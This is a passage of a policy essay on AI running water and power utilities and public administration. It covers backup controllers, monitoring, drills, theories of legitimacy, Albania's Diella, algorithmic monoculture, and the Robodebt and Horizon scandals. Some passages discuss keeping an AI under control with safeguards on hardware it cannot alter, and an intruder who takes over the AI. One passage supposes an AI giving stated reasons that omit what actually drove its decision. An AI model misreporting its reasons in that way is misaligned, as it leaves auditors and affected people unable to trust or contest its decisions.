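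A drill can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply. The utility should therefore run its first drill in one zone, on a mild day, with full reservoirs and a clear rule for when to stop.

### Five events at one water utility

**Bad update** A new version of the AI underestimates demand on public holidays. The utility tests it in one zone for three weeks that include no holiday, then installs it everywhere. On the next holiday, the reservoirs fall to 2.6 million litres and the simple controllers start the pumps. Customers notice nothing, and engineers restore the old version that afternoon.

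At 5:21 p.m., the supplier disables its model. The simple controllers work without it, so they keep the reservoirs full, although this means buying electricity at daytime prices. The second supplier's model takes over the planning the next morning. Without those nightly trial plans, connecting it could have taken months.

If an intruder takes over the AI and orders every pump to stop, the simple controllers override the order as long as they run on separate hardware that the AI cannot alter. If the intruder can reach the controllers too, as attackers reached the substation devices in Ukraine, crews have to start the pumps by hand. Zones help because crews can start with the zone whose reservoir is lowest.

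**A false sensor reading.** One reservoir's level sensor sticks at 8 million litres while the pumps are off. The simple controller doesn't react, because it uses the same sensor, and a second supplier's AI would make the same mistake. A separate monitoring system compares the level with the flow. If 600,000 litres leave in an hour and none arrive, the reading should fall by that amount. When it doesn't, the monitoring system raises the alarm within an hour or so. The reservoir would take nine hours to reach the threshold.

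An AI running the water supply could wrongly shut off a tenant's water because it confuses them with a previous tenant who left unpaid bills. No technical safeguard would react, since every pump, pressure reading and reservoir would be normal. A simple rule could block the command unless an official had confirmed the name and the notice period. Without that rule, the tenant would need to reach someone independent of the AI who could reopen the valve that day.

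In the table, "stops" means customers would probably notice nothing, and "limits" means the safeguard would reduce the number of people affected or the recovery time.

| Safeguard | Bad update | Supplier cut-off | Attack | False sensor | Wrongful disconnection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones | Limits | – | Limits | Limits | – | Valves and spare capacity in each zone |
| Simple controller | Stops | Stops | Limits | – | – | Verification; fuller reservoirs |
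| Separate monitoring | Limits | – | Limits | Stops | – | A second set of sensors |
| Disconnection rules and a separate complaints office | – | – | – | – | Limits | Staff; slower debt collection |
| Staged updates | Limits | – | – | – | – | Slower security fixes |
| Local agents under a lead | Limits | – | Limits | – | – | More software to maintain |
| Tested second supplier | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | – | A second contract and regular trials |
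| Drills | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | – | Staff time and dearer electricity |

A utility that could afford only three of these safeguards should probably choose the simple controllers, the separate monitoring and the complaints office. Together they deal with four of the five events fairly well. A skilled attack would still be the hardest to contain, because an intruder can look for a weakness that several safeguards share.

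### The Carnegie agenda

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is guarding against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. AI and infrastructure also depend on each other, because data centres need power, water and telecommunications. Pendleton and colleagues expect people to have fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course as AI replaces workers.

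They propose applying established methods for making risky technology resilient, starting now, before changing course becomes too expensive. They address this agenda to all branches of the federal and state governments, to businesses and to non-governmental bodies. The argument about timing is convincing, because adding a simple controller while the AI only schedules pumps is much easier than adding one after it has taken over a dozen connected jobs.

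Kolasky has separately called for companies and governments to map, harden and stress-test the systems that AI runs on (*From Code to Concrete*). For the city, mapping would mean asking both AI suppliers which data centres they use and where those get their power. Only the suppliers can answer, so the utility would need a contractual right to the information or a regulator that could demand it.

PCAST's earlier plan assigned similar work to particular bodies. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, the agencies responsible for each sector and industry councils would define the minimum service that operators must deliver even in a crisis. Operators would have to take part in stress tests, and company boards would have to give resilience more time and money. CISA would work with local utility commissions to ensure this investment happened. A minimum service level has the advantage of leaving the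 choice of technology open. For example, a regulator could require the city to deliver 50 litres of water per person per day for two weeks without its AI, and let the utility decide how.

Small utilities may not be able to pay for a second supplier or a separate set of sensors, and their customers will see higher bills long before they see any benefit. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, and The IT Nerd reports that these include better funding for operators that lack resources. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country's long-run gains from AI depend partly on how much it loses to accidents and disruption, which gives governments a self-interested reason to pay.

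### When safeguards backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding backups can make a system less safe, partly because they add complexity. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety device came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The eight safeguards in the table form 28 pairs that might interact. For example, a simple controller might start every pump just as a zone closes its valves, and burst a pipe.

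Sagan was writing mainly about guards at nuclear sites, where each additional guard raises the chance that one is secretly working for the attackers. Similarly, each extra system that can shut a valve gives an intruder another way in.

Backups can also divide responsibility among so many people that nobody feels responsible. The monitoring team may assume that the AI checks its own sensors, while the AI's supplier may assume that the monitoring team checks them. AI agents in teams have shown the same tendency.

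Finally, people may take more risks because they have a backup. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the second seal in its rocket joints made managers more willing to accept damage to the first. A water manager might keep 3 million litres in the reservoirs instead of 6 million, expecting the simple controller to step in. If a burst main then drained 2 million litres an hour with the pumps off, the water would fall to the fire reserve in half an hour instead of two hours.

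These are good reasons to choose a few simple safeguards, but not to do without them. The utility can make one person responsible for each safeguard, test the safeguards together as well as separately, and forbid managers from relying on the backup when they set reservoir levels. It can also prefer safeguards that only raise an alarm or refuse a command, since these have fewer ways to cause harm than ones that operate equipment.

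### Many authorities, one network

Elinor Ostrom's polycentric governance arranges institutions in a similar way to these designs. Local bodies make most decisions, as the zones do. Wider agreements set common limits, and courts or other outside bodies settle disputes.

Ostrom's early research was on a shared groundwater basin near Los Angeles, where cities and companies were pumping so much that seawater was seeping in. Over about two decades, the users formed an association, negotiated cuts in pumping through a court case, and created a public district that charged for pumping and refilled the basin, all without a single authority taking over. Ostrom and colleagues later found that irrigation systems run by farmers in Nepal usually got more water to the fields at the far end than government-run ones did. The comparison is not an experiment, and farmers may have kept control mainly of the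 systems that were easier to run.

Polycentric arrangements may help with modern networks too. *Into the next generation of digital protection AI resiliency* (2025) credits much of the improvement in telecommunications reliability to replacing monopolies with several networks. But customers can switch phone networks during an outage, whereas a household normally has only one water main.

The groundwater users also had years to negotiate, because seawater moves slowly through rock, whereas a power grid can collapse in minutes. In August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio power company failed, its operators didn't realise lines were going down, and the neighbouring organisations couldn't see enough of the network to step in. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. In 2005, Congress made the previously voluntary reliability standards mandatory.

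Tightly coupled networks therefore need rules that are set before an emergency. The city's zones could have separate managers, different AI suppliers and their own refund policies, but their managers would have to accept binding pressure limits, share live readings, and agree on when a zone may disconnect and who can order it to reconnect.

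## Can administration by one AI be legitimate?

Whoever makes the rules for an essential service also needs the right to make them. A water utility could have separate zones, simple backup controllers and regular drills, and its customers could still object that nobody gave an AI the authority to decide whose supply goes off. A long record of safe operation would not fully answer them, because good results are only one possible source of that authority.

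### Input, throughput and output

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, asks why people might be obliged to obey a collective decision they disagree with. He finds two answers in Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say, so that decisions reflect what they want. Output legitimacy comes from serving the common interest by solving problems that people cannot solve alone or through markets.

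Output legitimacy requires more than efficiency. Scharpf also includes protection for minorities and individuals through constitutional rights, independent courts and similar checks. A water utility that kept pressure steady in the rest of a city by cutting off the same street in every drought would have poor output legitimacy, even if its average service was good.

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds throughput legitimacy to input and output legitimacy. Throughput legitimacy comes from an open and fair process between the public's demands and the final decision. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) lists five criteria: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. According to Schmidt, a good process cannot make up for poor input or output, but a bad process can undermine both.

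A single AI administrator could leave elected councillors with less to decide, even though residents would keep their votes. If a council tells the AI only to run the water supply well, the AI has to decide what "well" means. AI could also give people more of a say. A city of 400,000 could ask every resident how to ration water in a drought, and an AI could read all the answers, which few councils could afford to have staff do. Still, answering a questionnaire gives residents much less power than being able to vote out whoever reads the answers.

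Using one AI system could also either strengthen or weaken throughput legitimacy. The system can keep a complete record of its decisions, apply the same policy to everybody, and explain a bill at any hour in the customer's own language. But its explanation may not match how it made the decision, and a customer who wants a different policy still has to find a person with the power to change it.

The best case for the legitimacy of administration by a single AI is the results it could deliver. Central operators of US electricity grids cut production costs by about 5%, and an AI might do better. However, that figure describes ordinary years, and the harm from a single nationwide failure could outweigh years of small savings.

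### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher makes a well-known argument that algorithms threaten legitimacy in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information and the decisions, and so limit how people can take part. People may still supervise such a system.

Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's work on epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If results make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at getting good results, it seems that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because he thinks governments must justify their procedures with reasons that citizens can understand. Danaher applies the same standard to algorithms:

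1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Increasing reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free shelf, so very different products end up side by side. The workers understand that the company does this to save space and time, but they can't find anything without the software. He fears that people could come to depend on software for public decisions in the same way.

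Danaher thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors an algorithm uses to pick out likely tax evaders, because the tax authority can use force against taxpayers. They don't need every technical detail, but in his view it isn't enough to know only that an algorithm makes the selection.

He gives three reasons why such understanding is hard to provide. First, companies and governments keep many algorithms secret. Second, when a system learns its own rules from data, even its programmers often can't explain why it produced a result. Third, each new algorithm is usually built on top of others, so understanding one may not explain what they do together. A single AI might reduce the third problem by replacing many separate programs, but it would make the second worse if nobody could interpret it.

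Danaher thinks that results and process both matter, so opacity is a cost to weigh against benefits such as electricity grids that make better use of renewable energy, rather than a decisive objection. He argues against dismantling algorithmic systems. He also doubts that human review alone can solve the problem, because reviewers may not understand the algorithm, and if only experts can, people have merely exchanged algocracy (rule by algorithm) for epistocracy (rule by experts).

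Another remedy Danaher considers is to give everyone an AI assistant that explains the public algorithms, but he worried that people would then defer to their assistants instead of understanding anything themselves. Chatbots can already explain a benefits rule or help someone write a complaint. A single administrator would add a more practical problem, because if a claimant's assistant runs on the same model as the benefits office, it may well make the same mistake and tell the claimant that a wrong decision looks correct.

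### Lazar's duty to explain

Seth Lazar, another philosopher, argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that power over others is generally permissible only if the people using it follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to use it. Members of the community must also be able to tell whether both conditions hold. Officials who govern with opaque computer systems therefore owe the public an explanation of how they decide, including how they use those systems, because the public can't otherwise tell whether the conditions are met.

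Lazar argues that an explanation is owed to the whole community as well as to the person affected. Suppose a utility tells each household that it cut off their water because of an unpaid bill. Every explanation could be true even if the utility disconnected poor streets after one missed payment and rich streets after four. People could see this difference in a table of disconnections by district, but not in a single letter.

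It is less clear how much the explanation has to contain. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), citing Lazar, lists whether a functional explanation is enough for procedural legitimacy as a topic for research. A functional explanation covers what a system does and for what purpose, but not its inner workings. If an AI ran a water utility, the public could check a great deal using its goals, rules, error rates and results in each district, but would learn almost nothing from the billions of numbers inside the model. An opaque model could therefore pass Lazar's test if the utility published enough about how the model behaves.

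### Officials are opaque too

Defenders of AI administration can point out that people rarely understand existing bureaucracies either. Danaher accepts this but calls our deference to experts a compromise we should improve on if we can. Ordinary software can be just as hard to understand. Rystrøm and colleagues note that thousands of hand-written rules can interact in ways nobody can follow. Even a simple rule can have effects its authors missed. One that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months may discriminate against women on maternity leave.

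An AI may be easier to examine than an official in one respect. An auditor can give it the same claim a thousand times and change only the postcode. If the decision changes with the postcode, and the AI's stated reasons never mention it, the auditor knows the reasons are incomplete. Nobody can run that test on a benefits officer, because the officer would remember the claim. But a court can question the officer under oath and punish lies, and nothing comparable works on an AI.

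So opacity by itself seems a weak reason to prefer officials over an AI. It does the most damage when it hides something people have a right to object to, such as discrimination or a broken promise, and nobody else can find it.

### Delegating technical decisions

Democracies also let unelected specialists make many decisions, such as setting interest rates. Schmidt notes that scholars have mostly tied the legitimacy of bodies such as the European Central Bank to how well their policies perform. Lawmakers choose the goal, the specialists pursue it, and lawmakers can change the law if they don't like the results.

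This model seems to suit the chlorination of drinking water. Almost everyone wants safe water, a laboratory can check whether it is safe, and residents do not need to help choose each dose. Danaher's first premise is too strong if it requires participation in every decision, but it is more plausible if people can participate by choosing the goals and limits.

Delegation works well when people agree on the goal, can check the results and can take the job away. A service that runs on a private company's AI may be hard to check. Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues (2026), in *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services*, raise this problem for forecasts and advice about climate risks, warning that these services may lose legitimacy if they depend on private models and data centres without arrangements that put public value ahead of profit. A public body could meet part of this objection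 by insisting on the right to audit the supplier.

### Which district loses power first?

In an electricity shortage, a technical task can quickly become a political one. Suppose a grid is 50 megawatts short on a hot evening, and the operator can fix this by disconnecting any one of three districts.

| District | Residents | Business losses per hour | Residents who rely on medical equipment at home |
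|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, mostly factories | 8,000 | £900,000 | 60 |
| Hillside, large houses | 20,000 | £300,000 | 15 |
| Oldtown, small flats | 45,000 | £150,000 | 200 |

Engineers can work out how large the shortage is, how long it will last and which switches are safe to open. In this example all three choices are safe, so there is no technical reason to prefer one. Harbour should lose power first if the aim is to disconnect the fewest people, Oldtown if it is to protect businesses, and Hillside if it is to protect people on medical equipment. If fairness means taking turns, each district should lose power for 80 minutes of a four-hour shortage.

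If an AI is told to minimise total harm, somebody still has to choose a value, v, for an hour without power for one resident, so that the AI can compare business losses with people's discomfort. That value could easily end up as one line in a settings file, but it determines which district is disconnected. Disconnecting Harbour costs £900,000 + 8,000v an hour, Hillside £300,000 + 20,000v and Oldtown £150,000 + 45,000v. Oldtown is the cheapest to disconnect if v is below £6, Hillside if it is between £6 and £50, and Harbour if it is above £50.

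Economists can estimate v by asking people what they would pay to avoid a power cut, but richer people can pay more. If the answer is £12 an hour in Hillside and £4 in Oldtown, disconnecting Hillside costs £540,000 an hour and disconnecting Oldtown costs £330,000, so Oldtown loses its power. If everyone's hour counts as £12, disconnecting Oldtown costs £690,000 an hour, and Hillside loses its power instead. Whether to count everyone's hour equally is a political choice.

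Speed is a poor reason to let the AI choose who loses power first. When a grid is about to collapse, automatic devices have to disconnect customers faster than a person could decide, but people can choose the order months earlier. Britain's plan for long shortages, the Electricity Supply Emergency Code, divides customers into groups that take turns losing power for about three hours, and protects some essential sites. An AI could run such a plan very well by forecasting the shortage, warning the households whose turn is next and reconnecting them early if demand falls.

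However, no plan will cover everything. Suppose it is Oldtown's turn on the hottest night of the year, and the AI predicts that several elderly residents will die if it follows the rota. Most people would want it to depart from the plan, or at least wake someone who can. The authority that wrote the plan should therefore also decide who can grant exceptions, and publish each one afterwards so that residents of Harbour and Hillside can see why they took Oldtown's place.

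### What singleness adds

All of this would also apply to a utility that used a dozen automated systems. Putting one AI in charge raises further problems, because people may be unable to leave it, compare it with an alternative or take away its mandate.

Most households have never been able to choose their water or power supplier, so putting an AI in charge of these services does not take that choice away. People lose more choice when one AI serves many towns or offices. A family that dislikes one town's rationing policy can in principle move to another, and a business can look for a district that issues permits faster, but moving won't help if the same AI applies the same policy everywhere.

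Scharpf points out that a uniform policy fits people's preferences less well when those preferences differ. Suppose the north and south of a country each have 100,000 people. In the north, 70% want power cuts to rotate, while in the south 70% want factories protected from cuts. If each region chooses for itself, 140,000 people get the policy they prefer. If either policy applies nationwide, only 100,000 do. A single AI could easily follow a different rule in each region, so this supports letting regions set their own rules more than giving them separate AIs.

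When one AI decides every benefits claim in a country, people can compare its results only with those of the past and of other countries. This weakens output legitimacy in particular, because people can hardly credit an administrator for good results without knowing how a competent rival would have done. The government could leave a small share of the claims to human officials or another system, partly for comparison.

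The most serious problem arises when nobody can withdraw the AI's mandate in practice. Letting elected representatives set the AI's goals and dismiss it is a good answer to doubts about legitimacy, but only if they can run the service the next day. Even the Pentagon needed about seven months to stop using Claude. If replacing a utility's AI takes three years, councillors elected for four years on a promise to replace it would have at most a year left when they finished. A council that has never rehearsed running the service without the AI has the legal right to dismiss it but little practical ability to do so. Drills and a tested second supplier therefore help to make the arrangement legitimate as well as resilient.

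### What people believe

Public acceptance would not give an AI administrator the right to decide, but it matters in practice. In a drought, for instance, a utility relies on millions of people to stop watering their gardens when it asks.

In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were against. The answers may reflect people's feelings about their politicians more than their views on AI, so they may overstate how willing the public is to be governed by it.

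Experiments are more informative because they vary who decides and keep the rest the same. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich reported one with 572 people in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020). Participants judged decisions made by EU politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by both together. They thought politicians deciding alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the quality of the process and the results about the same whether politicians decided alone or with AI. They tended to see an AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

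The arrangement these participants liked least is the one most like administration by a single AI. But they were judging political decisions, and they might have objected less to an AI setting pump schedules. The finding also dates from before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed.

Explanations seem to increase trust in some decisions. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested how people reacted to an algorithm involved in refusing a visa and in flagging someone for suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection, though the effects were not consistent across the two cases. This fits Lazar's emphasis on explanation, but a convincing explanation can also increase trust in a bad system.

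*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, 2025) comes closest to testing the problem of a mandate that nobody can withdraw. Its survey experiment covered tax, welfare and law enforcement. When people read about the efficiency gains from AI, they trusted the institution more but felt that citizens had less control. When the descriptions emphasised that decisions might be hard to understand, challenge or reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The paper warns of "failure by success", in which early gains hide long-term risks to legitimacy. A utility could therefore satisfy its customers for years, then quickly lose their trust once they discovered that it could not switch the AI off.

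All these participants were reacting to short descriptions of AI systems. People who had lived under one for ten years might be more comfortable with it, or less comfortable if, for example, it had wrongly cut off a neighbour's water.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania has given an AI the title of minister, but very little power. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Tenders are a plausible place to use AI because software can't take bribes the way an official can.

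Diella's legal basis is weak. A presidential decree of 12 September made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, according to AI World. The president's office said that the decree appointed only the prime minister and that the ministers would follow later (Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*). Diella was not among the 16 cabinet members the president approved on 15 September. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) adds that Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. Legally, Diella seems to be the prime minister's project rather than a member of the government.

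Rama's responsibility for Diella makes it clear who should answer for its mistakes. But he also leads the government whose contracts Diella is supposed to keep free of corruption. BiEPAG (2025), a group of policy researchers who work on the Balkans, objected that Rama had created the post without public debate and that no independent watchdog could examine how the AI works. The group feared that corruption could continue behind a display of innovation. Channels TV reported that the opposition took its concerns about accountability to the Constitutional Court.

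Diella's work as a minister has been mostly ceremonial. On 18 September 2025, the government played parliament a video of the avatar calling itself "constitutional". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes. Diella won an award for government innovation in Dubai in February 2026. That month, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that it was still technically a chatbot, and an IT expert said there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, was suing for €1 million, saying she had agreed only to their use for a website assistant. The government rejects her claim.

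A bigger embarrassment is the corruption investigation into the agency that built Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August 2026, prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but not indicted them. The contracts for Diella itself were not among the suspect tenders. The investigation was still open when Diella completed its first year in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The accusations remain unproven, but they expose a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible minister, because people who can be bribed still write the software's instructions and supply its data.

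In November 2026, Rama said that Albania was ready to start building a new electronic system for public purchasing. Diella would collect a company's documents from more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. The government's summary says that humans will still make the decisions (Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella. The economy minister aims to bring AI into purchasing the following autumn, apparently in 2027 (Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*).

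So there is no record yet of whether Diella makes purchasing more honest. In the same speech, Rama said that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, had fallen from 31% of purchasing procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If his figures are right, nearly all of that drop came from changes to the law and how officials work, before Diella helped award any contracts.

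## What can a person do when the only system decides wrongly?

A company that loses a public tender in Albania can look for private customers, but if a country's only benefits office wrongly refuses someone's claim, that person has nowhere else to apply. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about a similar problem in hiring, where many employers may use the same algorithm to choose among applicants.

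### The dispute over exclusion

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an algorithm used widely enough can shut the same people out everywhere, and that this is unfair to them even if the algorithm is usually right. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), which takes up their argument, reports that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies used the same service to screen CVs. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call shutting out the same people everywhere "outcome homogenization". In their tests, decision-makers that shared training data were reliably more likely to fail the same people, but the results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model.

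Improving one system may not help the people whom every system fails. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech. When one of them became more accurate, it mostly helped people whom the others already classified correctly.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people miss out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. They also argue that someone rejected by one employer can still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm. The runner-up at the first firm becomes the top candidate at the second, because the winner has already taken a job.

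In the simulation of 20 employers, many applicants got no interview anywhere, but Hedden and Raghavan would answer that an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

### Three candidates and two firms

They illustrate the point with candidates A, B and C and two firms that hire one person each. Firm 1 chooses first. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

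If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C comes last in two of them, so C has a one in three chance of being left without a job.

If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C misses out if Firm 1 picks A and Firm 2 prefers B to C. Two of Firm 1's six rankings put A first and three of Firm 2's six put B above C, which makes six pairs. C also misses out in the six pairs where Firm 1 picks B and Firm 2 prefers A to C. C therefore misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs, or one in three again.

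The answer changes if we know more about the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts all the members of one group or another at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a whole group, while separate ones might leave someone from every group with a job. If no algorithm is that biased, only separate algorithms can exclude a whole group, because a person who comes second on every list gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither arrangement is clearly riskier, but add that discrimination may be easier to find when every outcome follows from one ranking.

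Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even if it is more accurate than any firm's own, because several independent rankings contain more information than one. A single system could recover that information by averaging many algorithms' scores. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, averaging did slightly better than keeping the algorithms separate, but they doubt that anyone would pay to build all of them.

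One objection to relying on a single system is that it may stop learning. If a utility's AI refuses payment plans to customers with a certain history, it gets no data on whether they would have paid. With several separate systems, one would probably have offered those customers a plan.

### No second firm

The reply about numbers assumes a fixed number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would get jobs under separate algorithms, but they point out that this is only because there would then be more jobs. That is a good answer for hiring, but it doesn't apply to benefits, because the law usually entitles everyone who meets the conditions. When the office wrongly refuses one claimant, the benefit doesn't go to someone else instead.

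Suppose 100,000 eligible people apply for a payment and the system wrongly refuses 5% of them, or 5,000 people. If they could all try a second system with the same error rate and independent errors, only 250 would be refused twice. A second try would also let through more people who don't qualify. If each system wrongly approves 5% of them, 9.75% would be approved by at least one. Those wrong approvals would cost money, but the office owes the payment to the 4,750 eligible people the second system would approve.

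Claimants can't choose a second benefits office when people run the system either, but a new claim may reach a different official. A single AI would decide the new claim the same way. An appeal therefore has to give claimants what rejected job applicants get by applying to a second firm, which is a decision from a different decision-maker.

Electricity is a mixed case. In a shortage, the operator has to disconnect a fixed amount of demand, so some district will lose power whichever algorithm chooses it, and Hedden and Raghavan's reply about numbers holds. To the worry that the same people might lose every year, they answer that any decent algorithm would respond to changes such as a new qualification or a good year at work. That answer works less well for districts, which can't gain qualifications. If the ranking depends on where the factories and cables are, the same streets could lose power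 every time, unless the rules require districts to take turns. Disconnecting people for unpaid bills involves no fixed number, so it is more like benefits.

Competition also limits the harm in hiring, since a firm that looks beyond the shared ranking can find good people its rivals missed. Benefits offices don't compete for claimants, so they have no such reason to take a second look at someone who was rejected.

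### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to find people it believed it had overpaid. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

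Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office has a record of A$13,000 for the year. The system averages that over 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates a debt of A$2,600 that the person doesn't owe.

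The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

Officials had good reason to expect this. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in 2023. According to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the department that ran the scheme found in 2014 that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff worked out manually. Government lawyers advised the same year that averaging might not comply with the law. Staff had previously used averaging only rarely, and usually with other evidence that the person's income was steady.

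People could appeal to an independent reviewer, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which got the law right. On 8 March 2017, it ruled in one case that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal or change the system, which ran for another 32 months. The Canberra Times reports the commission's finding that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the case public. The government kept the rulings from the public by accepting its losses in individual cases.

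The ombudsman also investigated. Officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then falsely claimed that they had dealt with the problem it raised. Both departments involved later cited the ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. The commission judged Robodebt a massive systemic failure on which individual review "could make no impression".

The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of nearly A$4.8 billion, but it saved about A$406 million and spent about A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up, a net cost of A$565 million. Compensation has added to that. A first settlement in 2021 was for A$112 million, and the judge who approved it saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. After the royal commission uncovered much more such evidence, the claimants went back to court. In June 2026, a judge approved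 a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

### Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system, in its branches in 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees already knew Horizon could show losses that had never happened. Postmasters, who run the branches, complained almost at once, but the Post Office insisted for years that the data was always accurate. It made postmasters repay the imaginary losses, suspended thousands of them, and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting.

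The inquiry estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people based on Horizon evidence. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. Families attribute 13 suicides to the false losses. The inquiry's chair could not establish the cause of each death but considers the link a real possibility.

Many of the accused pleaded guilty to false accounting, probably because their lawyers told them that a conviction for theft would mean prison. Each plea would have made Horizon look more reliable. Between 50 and 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted, yet others were still prosecuted.

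English law made computer evidence hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that computers worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The best evidence was in Fujitsu's error records, which postmasters usually couldn't see. It took a lawsuit by about 555 claimants, decided in their favour in 2019, to establish publicly that Horizon had produced false losses. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once, because the courts were taking too long case by case.

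### Why a good record proves so little

In both scandals, people had to prove that the system was wrong. Robodebt treated the averaged figure as correct unless the person sent better information, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. Postmasters had to explain losses that existed only in Horizon's records.

A court needs to know how often a system is wrong when someone is accused on its evidence, and the system's overall accuracy can be a very poor guide to that. Suppose that in one year an accounting system creates a false loss at 50 of 10,000 branches, and staff steal from another 20. The system is free of such errors at 99.5% of branches, but of the 70 branches that show a loss, it is to blame at 50, or 71%.

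Both systems used rules written by people, not modern AI. Rystrøm and colleagues call such systems hand-coded and warn researchers against applying findings about one kind of system to another. A modern model could read payslips and would probably detect that someone who worked for half a year did not have a steady income. But a hidden fault in a trained model would be much harder for a claimant to find than the one in Robodebt, which lasted more than four years even though anyone could check its sums by hand. The worst failures in both cases were human, because officials and managers carried on after being told of the problem. With a more accurate system, they would have fewer mistakes to defend but could dismiss each complaint more easily.

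### What contestability requires

Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision that affects them and have it changed. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people need an individual right to do this as well as audits and other checks on the whole system. They note that this right can take the form of precise rules or broad standards, and can guarantee a procedure alone or a particular result as well. American credit card law, for example, uses precise rules: the card company must acknowledge a disputed charge within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles, and it can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

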